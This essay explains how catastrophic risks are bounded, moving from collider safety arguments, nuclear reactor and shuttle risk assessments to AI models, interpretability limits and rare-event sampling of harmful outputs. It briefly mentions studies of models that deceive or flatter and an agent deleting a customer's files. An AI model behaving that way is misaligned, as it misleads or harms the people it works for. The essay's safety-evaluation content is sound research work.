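Particle physicists faced a danger that would not have been limited in this way. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how public worry spread after the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned that such machines might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Wilczek called a disaster "not plausible", and later joined three other physicists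 in reviewing the risk.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues dismissed black holes because they calculated that gravity in the collisions would be about 10²² times too weak to form one. But theory gave no compelling limit on the chance of vacuum decay. In this scenario, empty space is not in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision starts a collapse that spreads through the universe at the speed of light.

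Jaffe and colleagues bounded the risk using cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding in space for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions of iron nuclei at RHIC's energies have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us by now. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime. Dividing the second number by the first gives a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays, and both colliding nuclei have to be gold, which cuts the natural count by a factor of 10¹⁰ and raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The gold figure depends on extrapolation, because nobody had measured such heavy nuclei at those energies.

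This is a zero-failure test with an enormous number of trials. It bounds the total risk from such collisions, including the risk from mechanisms no physicist has imagined. But this bound is far smaller than the chance that the argument contains a mistake, a problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg later analysed.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identifies one such mistake, which is to treat the Earth's survival as evidence that vacuum decay is rare. If vacuum decay had ever reached the Earth, nobody would be here to count collisions. Survivors would find no such disaster in their past even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, so they can't use their record to judge whether it is common or rare.

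Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed instead of the clean record. If regions of space are destroyed at random, once every τ years on average, a region survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions last long enough to form planets late, so most observers live on planets that formed early. If τ were 1.1 billion years, an observer would have only about a 0.1% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as the Earth, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. Natural collisions outnumber those in accelerators by at least 1,000 to one, so the yearly risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹².

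Over RHIC's ten-year life, that comes to 10⁻¹¹, a bound about 500 trillion times weaker than the original limit for gold. The very conservative ratio of 1,000 to one accounts for part of the difference.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that a fundamental error invalidates the new bound too. The Earth's late formation is informative only if a catastrophe can ruin a region before it has any planets, and most of the proposed disasters do not work that way. Hostile space-colonising robots, one of Tegmark and Bostrom's examples, would more likely attack existing planets than wait for new ones. If the danger starts only when a planet forms, early and late planets are equally likely to survive to a given age, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about τ.

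The objection does not seem to apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy empty regions as readily as inhabited ones. For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom also had evidence from places whose destruction we would have survived. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than twice as old.

### Are the natural collisions the same?

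Strangelets raise a different difficulty because beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave their products almost at rest, while whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon at nearly the speed of light keeps moving fast and may break up before it stops. This difference complicates the use of the Moon as evidence, even though Jaffe and colleagues estimated that cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, which has no atmosphere to shield it, without turning it into strange matter.

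Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore used collisions between pairs of cosmic rays in open space, some of which also leave slow products. Any dangerous strangelets among them would eventually drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. Critics pointed out that this argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second, but not long enough to reach a star, would be harmless in space and might still be dangerous in a laboratory on Earth.

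In 2008 physicists at CERN faced a similar problem with black holes that the Large Hadron Collider might produce. Black holes made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth, while slower ones made by the collider might stay. The physicists pointed to old white dwarfs and neutron stars, which still exist even though they are dense enough to stop the fast black holes.

Jaffe and colleagues answered that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and that an assumption that invalidates the bound does not make a disaster more likely. Their case was mainly theoretical. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable in bulk, long-lived when small, negatively charged and possible to make in a collision, and they considered each of these unlikely. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways the cosmic-ray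 limits could fail but agreed that these do not affect the theoretical arguments.

The cosmic-ray argument doesn't require knowing how a disaster would happen, but it does require enough physics to establish that the natural and artificial collisions are alike in every relevant way. This is fairly easy to establish for vacuum decay. For strangelets, physicists had to rely on mechanistic evidence, which is evidence about how the process works internally.

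### Would a new AI model qualify?

Felbamate and Waymo both had many trials that resembled later use. A popular general-purpose AI model collects trials even faster. If people hold 100 million conversations with it in a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will happen about 100 times that day. Before release, though, the developer has only its own tests. If 100,000 test conversations produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to 3,000 failures a day at that level of use.

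The trials also have to stay relevant. A felbamate tablet has the same chemistry every year, and a developer can keep a model the same by not changing its numerical settings. The operating conditions are much harder to control. Waymo chooses which streets its cars use, but the users of a general-purpose model bring it tasks that no tester tried, connect it to new tools, and sometimes search deliberately for inputs that make it fail. A developer could narrow the permitted uses until the tests covered them, but this would make the model less general.

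People notice a car crash or bone marrow failure without understanding the cause. Some AI failures are just as obvious, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but a security flaw in code that a model wrote may go unnoticed, and so uncounted, for years. Vacuum decay is the extreme case, because it would leave nobody to record it.

The FDA acted on felbamate after ten cases of anaemia, when the drug had harmed a small fraction of its users. A regulator can manage an AI model's minor, frequent harms in the same way, by letting the developer release the model gradually and count the harms. This method fails when the first failure could be a catastrophe, as it might be if a model helped someone start an epidemic. Felbamate's worst effects also seem to have depended on the individual patient's body, whereas copies of a model share the same settings, so one flaw can show up everywhere at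 once.

Past observations could help bound the risk of a collider catastrophe because comparable collisions had already occurred in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as extinction from engineered microbes, and a catastrophe caused by a new AI model belongs in this category. The closest thing to a natural record for AI is human history, in which billions of people have had general intelligence and none has ended the world. But nobody can make a million copies of a person overnight or connect them directly to a million computers. Before treating the human record as evidence about AI, a developer would have to show that such differences do not matter, which would require the mechanistic evidence that the record was supposed to replace.

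## What happens to a calculated risk if the model behind it is wrong?

A calculated risk is the probability of harm if the calculation is right. Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from particle accelerators below 1 in a trillion, but a reader who thinks there is a 1% chance of a mistake in their reasoning cannot simply adopt that figure. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains what such a reader should believe instead.

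### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord and colleagues split the probability of harm into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(harm | argument sound). Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is 1%, and the risk if there is a flaw is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(harm) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵

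The total risk is 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the calculated figure to one in a trillion would change almost nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist who had assessed the Large Hadron Collider spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It argues that an error in the reasoning behind such a figure is far more likely than an event with that probability.

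The effect on a risk bound is more severe. If an argument shows that the risk is at most B, but the reader has no idea how large the risk would be if the argument were flawed, the only safe limit is B plus the chance of a flaw. A 1% chance of a flaw therefore raises a bound of one in a billion to about 1%, and only a limit on P(harm | argument flawed) can lower it.

The flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. The theory was flawed when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from its heat loss, because nobody had yet discovered that radioactive decay warms the planet. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model applies a general theory to a particular case, and it can leave out something that matters there, such as an unlisted failure mode (the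 u of the earlier equation). It can also misjudge a failure mode that is on the list.

### How often do arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers as evidence about P(flawed). The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000. In a statistical model that assumed every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, the rate was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws should be higher.

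People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

None of these figures comes from safety calculations, and a rounding error in a medical paper seldom reverses its conclusion. The collider arguments are more relevant. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz used about 30 steps to derive their strangelet bound of about 2 in a billion per year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is more than a million times the bound. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Experts had checked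 the argument containing this flaw, but the corrected risk was still tiny.

### The hardest number to choose

If a safety argument fails, readers return to the probability of harm they would have assigned without it, and P(harm | argument flawed) should equal that probability. There is usually no record from which to calculate it.

Ord and colleagues considered a case in which society would accept the Large Hadron Collider only if the expected toll was at most 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if there is a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

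Jaffe and colleagues also had theoretical reasons, separate from the cosmic-ray evidence, to doubt that a collider could make a dangerous strangelet. Anyone who accepts those reasons may put the risk well below 0.15%, but the theoretical case could also be wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. A second argument helps less if it shares a theory or an author with the first. Ord and colleagues also recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

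A flaw in the model might mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, or that it is higher. A calculated risk of 50% could be far off in either direction, but one of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, so any large error must be an underestimate. Ord and colleagues answer the objection that the formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is harmless. They argue that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

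They also applied the formula to their own argument. In their example, setting each of the two uncertain numbers to 1 in 1,000 raises a calculated risk of one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who is 90% sure that this approach is mistaken should still estimate the risk at about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the original figure.

The numbers are still guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal in risk management, where analysts often have to derive disputed probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements. Past calculations give some idea of how wrong a careful analysis can be.

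### A bomb with a missing reaction

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific. Accounts of the predicted yield differ. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives five to six megatons, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives six to seven, and Ord and colleagues give four to eight. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, nearly twice the highest of these predictions.

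The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing crew, one of whom died.

A range such as four to eight megatons can cover parameter uncertainty but not model uncertainty. The designers could have tried every reasonable value for each quantity in their model without discovering that a reaction was missing. They missed it even though their field had excellent theory and they had obvious reasons to be careful.

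### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, was the first full-scale attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident. When Rasmussen proposed the work, according to the American Nuclear Society, a government adviser named Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces back the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The analysts put a probability on each branch and combined them.

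The study put the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the press release, a person living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

Congressional doubts led the Commission to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that its error bands were too narrow. The study had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods, and dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once. It also made choices that raised the figure, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The group considered it impossible in principle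 to list every accident sequence, so an analyst could only hope to show that the omissions were small.

The largest commercial reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the zero-failure rule, that record supports an upper limit of about 1 in 100 per year, so the remaining factor of 200 depended on the model. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience.

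*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a rejoinder from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic rather than too optimistic, and that at worst they understated the risk by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) announced that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. Ten weeks later the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted.

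In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared the predicted rate of core-melt accidents with the rate later observed worldwide. They counted three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate.

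Three accidents is a small sample, but chance alone doesn't explain them well. If the predicted rate had been right everywhere, the probability of three or more would have been 4%. The comparison is also rough, because the study covered American plants and not Chernobyl's Soviet design, and because Fukushima counts as one accident although three of its reactors melted down.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that analysts already knew. At Three Mile Island, control-room instruments gave the operators too little information to diagnose the problem, and the study had not considered this possibility when it estimated the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. On this reading, known causes produced one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000,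 so the listed part of the risk was about right and u was twice as large.

### One shuttle, two sets of odds

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

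Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as widely. Managers again gave 1 in 100,000 and the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers gave 1 in 300 and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Actual rocket launches were a better guide. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials set that record aside because those rockets were uncrewed.

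NASA officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" for the rubber seals in the booster rockets. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius, and in an experiment a seal failed only when it was cut to a full radius. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out that the next erosion would be three times deeper. NASA predicted erosion with a curve fitted to data, and some of the points lay at twice the predicted value.

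NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, by the time it retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of two or more losses was about 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

The engineers may also have been too optimistic about the early flights. A later NASA analysis used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at each launch, and put it at 1 in 12 for the first. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, gives 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger and quotes the programme's manager as saying "there was no way to know at the time". But an outside analyst had estimated about 1 in 35 in 1983. The hindsight figures also come from a model, and may be somewhat too high. At those odds, there was only about a 10% chance that all 24 flights before Challenger would succeed.

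Engineers already knew about the causes of the shuttle losses, unlike the instrument problem at Three Mile Island. According to Benjamin and colleagues, NASA knew before Challenger that cold could make the seals fail, and knew before the loss of Columbia in 2003 that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. It underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had survived them. A complete list of failure modes would therefore not have corrected the estimate of total risk.

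Benjamin and colleagues also compared the total risk early in a system's life with the part that came from known and well-understood causes:

| System | Early total risk compared with known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 times |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 times the study's prediction |
| Space shuttle before Challenger | About 5 times |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 times |
| Delta rocket, developed from the earlier Thor | About equal |

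Delta did well because its designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in Thor. The ratios are much smaller than the factor of 10,000 in the worked example, mainly because the known risks were larger. The reactor study omitted a risk of at least 1.5 in 10,000 per year, and including it would have at least quadrupled the predicted 1 in 20,000. Had the prediction been one in a billion, the same omission would have made it too low by a factor of at least 150,000. A regulator therefore can't apply a margin of ten from this table to very small calculated risks.

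### How ignorance fattens the tail

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that even if a model is wrong only about how widely outcomes vary, extreme outcomes are more likely than it implies.

Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, and disaster strikes if it goes six standard deviations above the average. If the analyst's estimate of the standard deviation is correct, the chance of disaster is about one in a billion. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the true standard deviation is twice the estimate. The threshold for disaster would then be only three standard deviations above the average, and the chance of crossing it would be about 1 in 740. Multiplying this by the 1% chance of the error gives a risk of about 1 in 74,000. This is the same calculation as before, with the wrong standard deviation as the model's flaw.

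Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, averaged over every possible standard deviation, weighting each by how well it fits the data. The forecast then follows a Student's t distribution, which has "fat tails", meaning that the probability of extreme values falls much more slowly than in a bell curve. More data makes the tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data it stays fatter than a bell curve's. With ten observations and no strong prior view of the spread, the chance of exceeding six estimated standard deviations is about 1 in 15,000. With 100 observations it is about 1 in 60 million, which is about 16 times the bell-curve figure.

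Weitzman's main example was climate change. From 22 studies and an allowance for extra gases released by warming soils, he estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude" and argued that their crudeness was part of the problem. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss has no finite value and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works, a result economists call the Dismal Theorem.

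Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that fat tails alone do not produce an infinite loss. Weitzman's theorem also assumes that people regard the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad, which would oblige society to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however improbable the impact. It further assumes a quantity with no upper limit, but Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by no more than about 12°C. Past warming also released carbon dioxide, so the raw correlation between the two overstates the gas's effect and gives an upper limit. Nordhaus also faulted Weitzman for averaging the extreme values of separate studies instead of combining their evidence, which would have narrowed the range.

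Weitzman had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do, so the loss remains practically unlimited. Nordhaus's objection is a strong argument against an infinite loss, but it does not justify going back to a thin-tailed distribution. The 1 in 15,000 figure in the bell-curve example does not depend on how bad the disaster is. An upper limit can rule out the most extreme outcomes, but someone has to know enough about the system to establish it, as Nordhaus did with ice cores.

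### What the calculations were good for

The Reactor Safety Study used a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Its defenders say that it is mainly useful for finding weak points, and that it can do this well even if the total risk it calculates is wrong. Lewis and colleagues largely agreed, calling the method sound and wanting the Commission to use it more. The Reactor Safety Study had found that a problem with a check valve, which should let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one common type of reactor. By 1978 the affected plants had dealt with the problem.

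The study had also identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Six months later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, coolant slowly escaped, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had missed the instrument problem, but regulators who acted on its ranking would have focused on the right kinds of failure.

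A comparison of two designs can be right even when the total risk calculated for each is wrong. If an analyst assumes that every pump fails a third as often as it really does, two designs that depend equally on pumps will both look too safe, but the safer one will still have the lower estimated risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took this view in 1979, when it let its staff use the study's estimates to compare designs, with due regard for the criticisms, but not as the main basis for a decision. A comparison can still mislead if one design has more failure modes that the analyst didn't list.

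The shuttle also shows how an incomplete risk assessment can be useful. If the risk just before Challenger was 1 in 10 and a detailed assessment would have captured only a fifth of it, the result would still have been about 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. NASA did not produce its first in-house assessment, which covered only part of the shuttle, until 1995.

Yet the later assessments were not enough to prevent the second loss, that of Columbia in 2003. An unpublished 1998 analysis had put the risk at 1 in 234. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study that strongly supports the method, found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights and dropped significantly only after events such as the two accidents had revealed its main sources.

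Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on the Reactor Safety Study but warn that its method assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. Reactor analysts could start from pumps and valves with known functions and, often, failure records. A large language model has no comparable list of parts, works in open-ended settings, and can fail in ways that hide the error. An analyst can still map how someone might use a model to cause harm and look for the step where a safeguard would help most. But adding up the mapped risks to get a total would repeat the most doubtful part of the reactor study, with much less knowledge of what the map leaves out.

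## Can the rare failures of today's AI models be bounded?

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a large language model can fail, so a developer who wants to bound its total risk needs a way to limit u, the risk from failures not on the list. One approach is to understand the model's internal mechanism well enough to rule out whole classes of failure. Another is to estimate how often the model produces harmful outputs, including those too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

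### How well do researchers understand a frontier model?

A language model contains layers of "neurons", simple units that each combine numbers from earlier in the network and pass on a result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the neurons do and how they together produce an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed the field and concluded that current methods do not fully explain many behaviours, struggle when inputs change, and are hard to apply to frontier models. One of the more detailed methods can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips for a model with 9 billion numerical settings, and frontier models are far larger.

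The most optimistic evidence concerns individual neurons. Many researchers had given up on studying them because a single neuron could respond to things as different as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The project's founder, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. The essay estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

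Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it was adding the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

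However, a given share of a model's neurons need not account for the same share of its behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour more closely. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they switched off all but the most active neurons and checked how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the model they tested, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons, or 7.8%, raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. So the model needs only a small fraction of its neurons to predict a typical token almost as well. But the 2.9% is an average over many tokens, and it would hardly change if the discarded neurons mattered only in one conversation in a million.

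inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the exercise on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token, against 37.9% for the smallest, but that smaller share was about twenty times as many neurons. An analyst would therefore have more to check in the larger model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders do not know whether the Goodfire findings apply to companies' unpublished designs.

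Even a careful explanation of how a model works can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained how small networks learn a kind of algebra, a second team found the explanation incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both had missed something. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much of a model they examined. For example, researchers who find no signs of deception in the most influential tenth of a model's components should claim only that they found none in that tenth.

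Two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. One reason is a worry that testers will learn less from a model's written reasoning, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down the steps.

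Developers also use alignment training to make models behave as intended. To count this training as evidence for a bound, they would need to show that the good behaviour carries over to new situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar problem. Researchers gave one copy of a model extra training on documents about well-behaved AI, and another copy on documents about misbehaving AI. The two copies scored about the same on realistic tests of chat and of agent tasks, where the model takes actions rather than only writing answers.

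Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had more success with ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. They had AI agents invent training methods against each one. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten failures already had a name and a public test, so such training can reduce the listed part of the risk but gives little information about u.

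### One in a million, 2,500 times a day

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a harmful output that occurs once in a million messages would appear about 2,500 times a day.

Developers can bound an average failure rate this low by testing a model and counting its failures. By the zero-failure rule, if three million answers to representative messages were all harmless, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one in a million with 95% confidence. A developer can generate that many answers, but judging them is harder. If an automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, people would have to check 3,000 false alarms.

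An average also hides large differences between requests. Nearly all the risk may come from a few requests, and the people who make them may want the harmful answer. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate each request's risk separately.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' training. They first generated one answer per request by taking the most likely token at each step, then generated 10,000 answers per request by sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities.

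| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who asked each question only once would have thought four of these models were nearly safe. The figures in the second column required more than three million answers per model, which would be expensive to collect routinely.

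### Making rare answers common

Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. The tester samples from a version of the model that produces harmful answers often, then corrects for having done so:

1. Record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with unsafe answers.
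2. Push the model's activity in that direction while it writes, which creates an unsafe version.
3. Adjust the unsafe version so that its harmful answers resemble the original's. The tester can change the strength of the push, blend the two models, or hand over to the original model after a certain number of tokens.
4. Sample answers from the unsafe version, have a judge mark the harmful ones, and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to write it.

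The estimate is

P(harmful answer) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k sampled answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The original model writes xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ), and the unsafe version writes it with probability q(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. Each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, which is 1/5,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version contains about 250 harmful ones, so their weights add up to 250/5,000. Dividing that by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

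In their experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for estimating the probability of flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions.

An estimate of this kind is not a bound, because it can be much too low. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the unsafe version gives the first kind half the time and the second kind only once in 10,000. A sample of 500 will miss the second kind about 95% of the time, and the estimate will then be half the true total. In the other 5% of cases, a single answer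 of the second kind carries so much weight that the estimate is about ten times too high.

The smallest estimates are also hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but a harmful answer with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many samples. They left out requests whose samples contained no harmful answers. For one request to Phi-4, they estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by sampling.

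### Splitting a rare event into common steps

A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. Splitting methods use this fact by setting a series of levels on the way to the rare event and estimating the chance of getting from each level to the next:

P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(event | last level)

The tester starts many attempts, drops those that fall short of the first level, copies those that reach it, and continues from there.

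Liu and colleagues use a related method called weighted ensemble sampling. It needs no unsafe version of the model, because the original model writes every token. An example with 100 answers to one request shows how it works:

1. Start 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01.
2. Pause after a few tokens and sort the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. Suppose 99 look harmless and one looks suspicious.
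3. Continue with 50 answers drawn from the harmless group and 50 copies of the suspicious one. The harmless group keeps its total weight of 0.99, and the copies share the remaining 0.01, so each carries 0.0002.
4. Let the model write on. The copies can now develop differently, and the tester can pause and sort them again.
5. Add up the weights of the finished answers that are harmful. If there are five, all of them copies, the estimate is 5 × 0.0002, or 1 in 1,000.

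If 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, an ordinary sample of 100 would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased however the tester sorts the partial answers, although poor sorting makes it less precise. They sort by the model's internal activity, which can indicate early in an answer whether the rest will be unsafe. On several safety tasks, the method made estimates more efficient and reliable for both small and large models. A tester can also reuse the same answers if the definition of harm changes, whereas importance sampling may require a new unsafe version of the model.

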